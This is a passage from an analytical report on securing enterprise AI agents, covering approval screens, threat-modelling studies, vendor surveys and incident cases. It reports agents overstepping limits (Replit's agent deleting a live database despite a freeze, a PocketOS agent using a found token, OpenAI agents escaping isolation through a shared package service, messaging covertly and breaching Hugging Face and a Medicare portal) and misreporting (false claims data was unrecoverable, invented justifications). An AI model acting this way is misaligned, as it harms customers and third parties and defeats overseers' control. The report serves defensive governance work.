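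Better approval screens might help. Li and colleagues found that warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, but that the effective ones interrupted the work and made checking easy. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), from November, recommends showing the approver the exact action, the original intention and the combined effect of the steps so far, with claims that the approver can check. A manager approving a payment should therefore see the order, delivery record and bank account taken directly from the accounting system. The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for these records; in the AISI replay, Mythos 5 often justified its attack by saying that the maintainer was simulated, and gave reasons that did not support this.

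### Whether threat models find the right threats

The evidence on threat modelling is limited. None of the following studies compares human-made and AI-assisted threat models for the same AI agent, and most tested ordinary software.

The most relevant study is *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026). It applied three threat-modelling methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and uses language models to produce market reports. The results were compared with OWASP's list of ten risks for applications built on language models, which is separate from its list for agents. Two of the methods found prompt injection, but none identified excessive agency, meaning that the system could do more than it should, or weaknesses in the software supply chain.

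Those omissions would be serious for the procurement agent. Its inflated-invoice path starts with a compromised tool and relies on the agent's right to approve payments, so a team that used only one of these methods might have missed it. The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to use their judgement to match threats to OWASP categories. Seven of the company's developers gave all three methods their lowest scores for finding threats that involve people as well as technology, which agrees with the researchers' result.

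AI tools can find more threats than older software, at least under favourable conditions. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, May 2026) compared an AI-assisted tool with Microsoft's conventional one on two applications deliberately built with known flaws. At its best, the AI tool covered 65 of the 70 flaws, while Microsoft's covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in an AI customer-support feature.

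The comparison favoured the AI tool, which the researchers had built themselves. Its figure of 65 combines its best results, including two runs merged into one, while Microsoft's tool ran once on each application. Without the extra documentation supplied in later runs, the AI tool covered 53. The researchers also did not count false alarms, so listing irrelevant threats did not lower a tool's score.

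AI tools look weaker when compared with people. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The AI tools performed poorly overall and were especially bad at finding the threats that experts had found. The software used to match threats by meaning may have missed some that people had worded differently, and newer models might do better.

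AI tools can also produce unusable output, which someone then has to sort through. In the test reported by *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (May 2026), some models invented categories or references, and others gave a STRIDE category and then contradicted it in their explanation. *AegisShield* (2025) ran its tool repeatedly and generated 540 threats for each case, far more than a purchasing team could discuss in a meeting.

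Combining people and AI seems more promising, though the best evidence comes from penetration testing, where people look for flaws by attacking a system. *Beyond Automation* (November 2026) compared 40 people in matched pairs. Those who could use a language model found an average of 9.4 serious flaws, while those who could not found 4.1. But the group without AI also had 16 findings that the other group missed, one of them critical. A company could combine the two approaches by asking its team to list threats involving the procurement agent before anyone looks at an AI tool's list.

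Even drawing the system, the usual first step, has weaker support than its popularity suggests. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students to separate real threats from invented ones. Students who already had one kind of diagram thought a data flow diagram was useful, but adding it didn't significantly improve their judgements. The experiment tested how well students checked threats, not how well they found them, so it is no reason to stop drawing the procurement agent's trust boundaries.

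### What test environments leave out

A benchmark has a known set of functions, so its designers can work out which ones each task needs. A company's agent may also hold rights that somebody added for a trial and forgot, or use a service account that other programs share. The seL4 experiment shows that a kernel can enforce a list of permissions, but it does not show that a busy purchasing department would write the right list.

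Experiments also leave out most of the pressure that people face at work. Nobody in Li and colleagues' study had a supplier threatening to stop deliveries, and the simulated approver in *Bounded Agents* never had a backlog. Real managers may approve more than these experiments suggest because delays cause them problems, or less because they could lose their jobs over a bad payment.

Attackers also adapt to defences. Dziemian and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who designed new attacks around the defences and defeated systems with no previously reported successful attacks. In Dziemian and colleagues' own competition, people could retry as often as they liked, but each attack had only one turn with the agent. A real supplier could send an invoice, read the agent's reply and adjust later messages over several weeks.

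A company can bring its own tests closer to these conditions. It could copy the procurement agent, with every permission it holds, into a system with dummy contracts and dummy money. Testers could then attack the copy, see which controls stopped them, and try again with that knowledge.

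## What surveys and usage data show

Most evidence on how many organisations use the controls described so far comes from surveys of managers and security staff. Security vendors paid for most of these surveys, and the figures often seem to contradict each other. Usage records and developers' published documents cover less, but they don't depend on people's opinions of their own work.

### Visibility, audit and permission limits

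Illumio, which sells software that limits how systems on a network connect to each other, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported the results in October. Of those surveyed, 70% now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

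The 70% measures a change, so it doesn't show how much freedom AI now has. A company that had let AI approve one kind of minor request would count. Darktrace, another security company, asked a narrower question in its survey of 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries in October and November 2025. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* reports that only 14% let AI take some actions alone in their security operations, while 70% required human approval, and the same company could be in both this 70% and the earlier one.

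The 84% and the 49% are also compatible. The head of purchasing may know that the procurement agent can open the contract repository but lack a record of each contract it opened. Visibility was much lower in a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by Rubrik, a data-security company. Only 23% reported full visibility into the agents operating in their environments, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. Full visibility is a stricter test, and it covers agents that employees set up without telling anyone.

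Another survey roughly supports Illumio's 49%. The research firm EMA asked 202 senior technology and security managers about agents in a study for the security company Cequence. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 46% could not easily and completely produce an audit trail of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days, which leaves at most 54% who could.

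Developers who can audit an agent may not do so. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% said they logged or audited the agents' actions. About a third of the respondents were freelance or independent developers, so many had no company system to do it for them.

Illumio's respondents also seemed inconsistent about permissions. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 69% consider restricting AI's access more important than trying to foresee each threat. But only 25% chose an explicit list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. The other 75% may still set limits, since a company could enforce a strict list of permissions and rank it third. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that organisations plan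 to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

More worryingly, 26% were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. An agent with that power could approve entries in the permission register, including its own.

### Telling agents from people

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, collected 228 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' identities and access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports as its main result that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's.

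The 68% figure is less alarming than it sounds. In the survey, 32% said they could distinguish the two "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, which would include anyone who could do it fairly well. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* also presents the figure as a share of workers, although the respondents were answering for their organisations.

In the same survey, 69% of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or the person who started them, but this includes the 44% of respondents who only "somewhat" agreed. If we count only the firmest answers, the results for the two questions are closer, as 32% said they could clearly tell agents from people and 25% said they could trace what agents did.

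Shared accounts are one likely reason. In the Alliance's survey, where respondents could choose more than one answer, 43% said agents typically act through a shared or generic service account, 31% under a human user's identity and 36% under a dedicated identity. EMA's results look much better. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 54.5% of EMA's respondents require and enforce unique identities for agents, and another 32.2% have the rule but don't enforce it consistently. But EMA asked mostly executives and directors about a rule, while the Alliance asked what happens in practice, so an IT director may have told EMA in good faith that the company enforces a rule its developers ignore.

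The two surveys differ even more on excessive permissions. SecurityBrief reports that 94% of EMA's respondents were confident their agents did not have excessive permissions, though only 33% enforced least privilege. In the Alliance's survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. That statement doesn't specify whose agents, and respondents may believe it more readily about other companies' agents than about their own.

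### Who owns agents

Several 2026 surveys cover ownership, but of different jobs. The Alliance and EMA published surveys, and so did Arkose Labs, which sells fraud-prevention software. For Arkose's *2026 Agentic AI Security Report*, a research company surveyed 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI in February.

| Question | Survey | Security's share | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who mainly decides how agents log in and get access? | Baron | 28% | Development or engineering 21%, IT 19%, identity team 9%, no clear owner 9% |
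| Who is responsible when an agent does something unintended? | Baron | 28%, including IT | Development or engineering 25%, business or product owner 18%, unsure 15%, several teams 9%, the user 6% |
| Who owns the risk from agents day to day? | Arkose Labs | 44.7% | Shared 34.7%, chief information officer or AI leadership 20.3%, business unit 0.3% |
| Who approves agents for production? | SecureWorld | 15.8% | Chief information or technology officer 54.5% |

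The first question roughly asks for a technical owner and the second for a business owner. Those should often be different people, so different answers don't prove that companies are confused. The low figures for business units are more informative, since an agent's business owner would usually work in one. But Arkose's 0.3% is one respondent out of 300, and Arkose did not survey people who run departments such as purchasing.

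In the Alliance's data, only 9% reported no clear owner for AI agent access, although no single department owns it at a majority of companies. The data don't support the claim in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* that "at most companies, nobody knows".

Naming a department as owner is also a poor substitute for naming a person, and none of the four questions shows whether each agent has a named owner. The closest figure is secondhand. Claw Times reports that in another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had defined ownership. If that is right, a company can truthfully report that its security department owns agent risk while most of its agents have no owner.

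Companies can't assign owners to agents they don't know about, and 47% of EMA's respondents could not reliably list all of theirs. *Global CISO Insights 2026*, from the identity software company Okta, draws on more than 300 security executives, fewer than half of whom confidently know where their agents are, what they can access and what they may do. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations over nine months and found one reason for hidden AI use. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes teams that stop asking for permission because a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval.

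### Why the incident rates differ so much

Estimates of how many organisations have had trouble with agents range from about half to nearly all. The lowest comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey that Zenity commissioned. The highest comes from Economist Enterprise research that Rubrik supported, as reported by the Australian news agency AAP. EMA's estimate, reported in Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026), falls between them.

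| Survey | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | A security incident related to an agent | Nearly half |
| EMA, for Cequence | An agent acting beyond its intended scope | 65% |
| Illumio | A security issue or warning sign related to AI, in the past year | 76% |
| Economist Enterprise, with Rubrik | A disruptive incident related to an agent | 98% |

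Illumio's category is very broad. Its most common item, at 35%, was AI recommending something that would have created a security risk if followed. A person may have rejected the recommendation, in which case nothing went wrong. Fewer respondents reported incidents closer to misused permissions: 26% said an agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, 24% that AI had accessed data it shouldn't have reached, and 24% that it had produced or triggered an unauthorised action.

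Economist Enterprise surveyed more than 800 business decision-makers. All of them ran agents in live environments, so companies with no agents could not lower its 98% figure for disruption. The figure is still hard to interpret without knowing how much disruption counted, since it could include both an agent that stops for ten minutes and one that pays a criminal $50,000.

### Which survey findings hold up

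The sponsors have a clear interest in alarming results. Vanson Bourne's *Cloud Security Index 2023* (2023), a survey company's description of earlier work for Illumio, explains that the research had to show Illumio as "thought leaders" and support its "demand generation efforts via media coverage". Such a purpose can affect which questions the company asks and which results it puts in the headline, even if nobody falsifies answers. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, but few responsible managers would say their controls needed no improvement.

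Definitions are another weakness. Press accounts of Illumio's survey switch between "AI" and "AI agents", so the 70% and the 49% may not describe the same systems. The Ponemon Institute's survey of 1,878 IT and security practitioners, sponsored by OpenText, did give respondents a definition. According to ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management*, the survey described agentic AI as able to make decisions, take actions and "learn on its own". By that definition, a procurement agent that pays invoices but never learns from them might not qualify as agentic AI.

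Large samples don't solve these problems. Arkose gives a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points, which is about right for a random sample of 300, but it doesn't describe random sampling. Careless and fake answers can also distort an online survey. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 251 because people finished too quickly, and others for reasons such as duplication or failed attention checks. Neither Arkose nor the Alliance reports how many responses, if any, it removed.

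Respondents are also judging their own organisations, and their answers vary with their position. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives said their security AI had high autonomy, compared with 14% of all respondents.

Comparisons between two answers from the same people are more reliable than either figure alone, because a biased sample affects both. Illumio's figure fell from 84% to 49% when the question became more specific, and EMA's fell from 94% to 33%. We can therefore be fairly confident that general assurances about agents overstate what companies could demonstrate. The finding that many companies lack complete audit trails is also well supported, since two surveys with different sponsors and wording found that roughly half of companies have them. Managers have little reason to understate their own controls, so the true share may be lower.

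The reported use of shared accounts and the split in responsibility between departments are also credible, although the exact percentages aren't. The incident rates depend too much on definitions to show how often agents cause harm.

The claim that agents need a new kind of security product has weaker support. In Illumio's survey, 82% said agents need fundamentally different controls from ordinary software. But when Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, who work in security, asked more than 300 professionals what they used, general-purpose tools and processes they already had came first and AI-specific products came last. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) found this surprising, given how many such products are on sale.

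### How people respond to agents' requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it acts unless the user changes the settings, and Anthropic's usage records show that users approve 93% of those requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure alongside its own survey of software practitioners, in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

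A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve by reflex. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 are harmful. A user who approves 930 may have refused all 20 harmful ones or none of them. Telling which requires knowing which requests deserved refusal. A company could test this with its procurement agent by adding a few fake invoices with obvious faults and counting how many the managers approve.

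The 93% also leaves out actions that no person was asked to approve. In Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, summarised in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic describes this as a gradual build-up of trust. According to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), however, manual approval is the default, and part of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to suit them. People who dislike giving agents freedom may also stop using the product before they reach 750 sessions.

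As users gain experience, the rate at which they interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. They seem to move from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something looks wrong. That can work for code, which a developer can often restore to an earlier version, but it is a poor way to supervise payments.

Wu and colleagues' survey, which ran in August and September 2026, suggests that knowing about the danger is not enough to make people careful. Of all respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical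 systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. Those who inspected the exact code changes did better on several dangerous types of action, including destructive commands and reading secret files. This fits the experimental evidence that approvers need to see the action itself. However, the developers reported their own habits, and coding agents ask for approval far more often than a procurement agent would.

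### What developers disclose about their agents

Customers also depend on what an agent's developer has tested. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents, with a cutoff date of 31 December 2025. They recorded 45 facts about each agent, had a second person check every entry, and gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes.

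The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents and documented such testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Only four agents had a safety document covering the whole agent. A test of the model alone leaves out the tools and permissions through which an agent can do damage.

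Information was scarcest for agents that automate business workflows, the products most like the procurement agent. Among these agents, 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Their builders often leave customers to set safeguards. Four of the 30 agents could act autonomously but had no documented way for a user to stop them.

The Index measures disclosure, so an empty entry doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Some developers may share results privately with customers, and only four companies sent the researchers substantive comments. The data are also almost a year old. But the count doesn't rely on managers' confidence, and anyone can check it against the same public documents. A company choosing a procurement agent could ask the vendor for the missing results, especially tests of the whole agent with the tools and permissions it will have.

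## What incident reports reveal about owners and permissions

Surveys can count incidents, but only a detailed report can show which permission an agent used and who was responsible for it. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 are reported in enough detail to show this. Three happened at ordinary businesses. In the other three, OpenAI and Anthropic were running models without their usual safeguards, so the models' behaviour is a poor guide to how agents would behave in, for example, a purchasing department. The two companies' mistakes with accounts, connections and warnings are more like those that ordinary organisations make.

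### Permissions that reached too far

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be restored, which was wrong.

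The agent could do this because it developed the application on the same database that the live version used. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the database still accepted the agent's commands. Lemkin owned the project and had the most to lose, but he had little control over the agent's permissions because Replit had designed the product that way. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

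PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had a similar loss in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was working on a test system when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, that held the live database and its backups. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane had not known that it could delete anything. Railway later recovered the data and changed the command so that deletions no longer take effect immediately.

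A permission register would not have helped PocketOS if somebody had copied the token's intended purpose into it, because the entry, "manage web domains", would have been wrong. A technical owner who tried the token on an empty test volume would have discovered the problem in a few minutes. A threat model should also have covered both deletions, since they are the kind of accident that STPA is designed to identify.

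The third business case involved stolen access rather than a misbehaving agent. Hundreds of companies had connected Drift, an AI chat product for talking to website visitors, to their customer records at Salesforce. Salesloft, which owns Drift, stored the token that each connection relied on. Attackers got into Salesloft's systems, stole the tokens and began using them on 8 August 2025 to copy customers' data. Google's investigators estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

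Ownership of those connections was split between each customer, which decided what Drift could read, and Salesloft, which decided how to protect the tokens. A customer could not inspect Salesloft's storage, but it could limit how a stolen token could be used. Okta reported that the attackers tried to use its token and failed because its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Dehghantanha's five kinds of adversary include someone who has taken over a connected service, so an ordinary threat model would have included this attack.

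### Connections that people thought were closed

In each of Anthropic's four cases, the company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) places the first three cases in or around a test environment run by another company, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Irregular. In the most serious of those three, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data from a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

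Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with its testing partner. The two organisations shared the environment, and apparently each relied on the other to isolate it. Asking what the models could do if the statement about internet access was false would have been enough to cover this in a threat model. Someone could also have tried opening an outside web page from the test environment before the first run.

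The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a connection that OpenAI had set up deliberately. During OpenAI's cyber security tests, the agents had no direct internet access, but they could get software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, which had internet access so that it could fetch the packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, many research workloads shared one credential for Artifactory by design. The agents used Artifactory to exchange messages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

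OpenAI owned the tests, the service and the credential, so no misunderstanding with a partner was involved. Its controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, so it had anticipated the general threat. Although the company did not know about the particular flaws, a team that drew a diagram of the system would have seen that the agents could reach the internet indirectly through Artifactory, and could have asked what would happen if the service failed to restrict them. OpenAI now accepts that cutting off direct access was insufficient while agents could reach shared services.

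From there, the agents used credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed publicly and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

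The Australian case is the hardest to describe in terms of permissions. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent had no account there, but a flaw let it send instructions to the server through the public reporting page. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

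Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, therefore had no credential to revoke. It owned the flaw in the portal, while OpenAI owned the agent and its internet access. A threat model of the portal should have included a stranger attacking its public page. OpenAI's threat model should have included an agent that tries to break in when it can't find data openly, especially as this one had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

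### Who noticed, and who could act

OpenAI had several warnings before the July attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a cyber security test. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused Artifactory to fail, responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared credential from new workloads. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day, and they attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

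OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. They could restart the tests, but another team had the information that might have persuaded them not to. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs should have led to a faster response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance.

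OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is more favourable than a test on an unfamiliar case would be.

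Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, KQED reports. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that traced the intrusion to its agents.

Anthropic found its first three cases by searching old test records after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar review. So in all three AI company cases, nobody responsible for the agents stopped them during the attack. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS were much easier to notice because the customers' data was gone. Similarly, a supplier will complain if a procurement agent misses a payment, but the company may never find out that the agent sent a contract to a competitor.

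### How long disclosure took

The delays in the Medicare case are unusually clear because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, using an inbox for security tips from the public.

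Staff first saw the email a day and a half later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI took too long to tell anyone, and Services Australia had no quick route from that inbox to the people who needed to know.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, 97 days after it happened. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the slow disclosure and that three other government systems were potentially compromised. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

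In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew for at least four weeks before it told the agency. It was much quicker with Hugging Face, which it told on 20 July, the day it found the link. It told the public on 21 July. Anthropic announced its earliest case, which dates from April, on 30 July, at least three months after it happened and nine days after OpenAI's announcement. In both the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, most of the delay came from the companies not noticing what had happened.

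Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens with Salesforce's help on 20 August 2025, 12 days after the theft began, and Google published its account six days later. Lemkin and Crane, who were customers and had no reason to protect the agents' makers, announced their own losses within days.

A company can prepare for this part with little effort. Its incident plan for the procurement agent could specify who will contact a supplier if the agent leaks that supplier's contract, whom they will contact and how soon. Otherwise the news may go to a general inbox and not be read promptly.

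### California's suit against OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face also had legal consequences. In a letter sent on 4 August, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general argued that earlier incidents had put OpenAI on notice. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the charity and the company it controls.

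The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

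California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would pay a total of $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. Either way, the orders would probably matter more than the penalties, since a judge could make some of OpenAI's voluntary controls compulsory.

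### What better ownership would have changed

These cases involve two kinds of failure. In a failure of ownership, nobody with the necessary knowledge and power closed a connection, narrowed a permission or acted on a warning. In a failure of model behaviour, the agent did something that its instructions or common sense should have ruled out. The theft of Drift's tokens involved only a failure of ownership. Replit's agent failed in its behaviour when it ignored a freeze and gave its user false information, but it could delete the database only because of how Replit had set up the product.

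No register would have recorded the causes of the OpenAI agents' behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test the agents were taking. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for another way, and some encouraged each other. A few refused to take part, one because the activity was "clearly unethical". OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer in the same test. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the agents' behaviour separately.

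This supports the objection that companies should spend their effort on better models and safer software instead of on ownership, because naming an owner in a register improves neither. A conscientious owner of Artifactory would probably have approved the agents' access, because the agents needed software packages and nobody knew about the flaws. In the Services Australia case, the agent had no permission on the portal that anyone could have removed.

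The objection is right about how these two incidents began, but less convincing about how long they lasted. Two weeks passed between the 27 June alert and the attack on Hugging Face. One person who knew what the May team had seen and had the power to keep the tests closed might have prevented the attack, even without knowing about any of the flaws. OpenAI's own remedy supports this, since the company is defining which teams must respond to misbehaving agents, who can pause them and who can approve a restart. Clearer ownership could also have shortened the Medicare disclosure by weeks, although it would not have stopped the breach.

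Companies have reasons to prefer blaming either the agent or its permissions for an incident. After the Financial Times linked Amazon's coding agent Kiro to an outage in its cloud business, Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was misconfigured access controls, not AI. A company that sells agents would rather blame an employee's settings. California makes nearly the opposite complaint about OpenAI, arguing that talk of "rogue" AI hides an ordinary failure of supervision. Both explanations can apply to the same incident, because an agent can choose a harmful action that careless permissions then allow.

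### What case reports cannot show

None of this shows how often agents cause harm, because calculating a rate also requires counting the times nothing went wrong. Anthropic provided one of the few such counts. In its July figures, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2026)), six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to the first three incidents. But those runs were security tests in which the models had been told to attack something, so the rate can't usefully be applied to an agent that pays invoices.

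Even that count was too low, because Anthropic's search had missed a fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The magazine reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more. A company may report no incidents because it has not looked for them.

Companies also don't publish every incident they know about. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The two counts might use different definitions, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. But outsiders who studied only the published cases would have seen about a third of the total, and the company chose which ones.

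Reports of incidents that controls prevented are even harder to find. Okta explained why the attackers' token had failed, but only because so many other companies had lost data in the same campaign. If a spending limit stops a procurement agent from paying a forged invoice, the company may record an ordinary rejected payment and never investigate. Case reports therefore describe many controls that failed and few that worked, so readers can easily underestimate the ones that work.

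Judgements about threat models are also made with hindsight. The path an attack took is easy to find once someone has published it, but a team working beforehand would have had to pick it out from many others. The answers in the table's fourth column mean that a careful team could have found the path, not that most teams would have.

### The six incidents compared

Disclosure times run from the first known harmful access or action.

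| Incident | Permission or connection | Who owned it | Would a threat model have covered it? | Who noticed | Time to disclosure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent could write to the live database | Customer owned the project; Replit designed the access | Yes, as an accident | The customer | Days, by the customer | Replit said it would separate development and live databases |
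| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stored tokens for customers' Salesforce data | Salesloft held the tokens; customers set their scope | Yes, as a compromised supplier | Salesloft and outside investigators | 12 days until Salesloft acted; 18 until Google's report | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Token for managing domains could also delete data | PocketOS created it; Railway set what it could do | Yes, if someone had tested the token | The customer | Days, by the customer | Railway delayed deletions |
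| Anthropic's four cases, announced July and September 2026 | Test environment connected to the internet by mistake | Unclear between Anthropic and its testing partner | Yes, by checking the isolation | Anthropic, in later reviews | At least three months for the earliest | Anthropic widened its search and commissioned an outside investigation |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Agent's internet access and a flaw in a public page | OpenAI owned the agent; Services Australia owned the portal | Partly, on each side | OpenAI, in a later review | 83 days to the agency; 97 to the public | Government taskforce, rapid review and planned law |
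| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Shared credential and a package service with internet access | OpenAI | The indirect path, but not the unknown flaws | Hugging Face | 9 days until OpenAI told Hugging Face; 10 to the public | OpenAI tightened isolation and began defining who can stop and restart tests |

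## What certification and attestation of agents cover

Companies that connected Drift to their Salesforce records could not inspect how Salesloft stored the tokens. Agent buyers have the same problem because few vendors will let every customer inspect their code and logs. A vendor can instead pay one outside assessor to do the inspection and share the result with customers. SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are the most relevant schemes for agents, and they examine quite different things.

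### What each scheme examines

A SOC 2 audit produces an attestation report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, and only an independent accounting firm can sign the report. The criteria always cover security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

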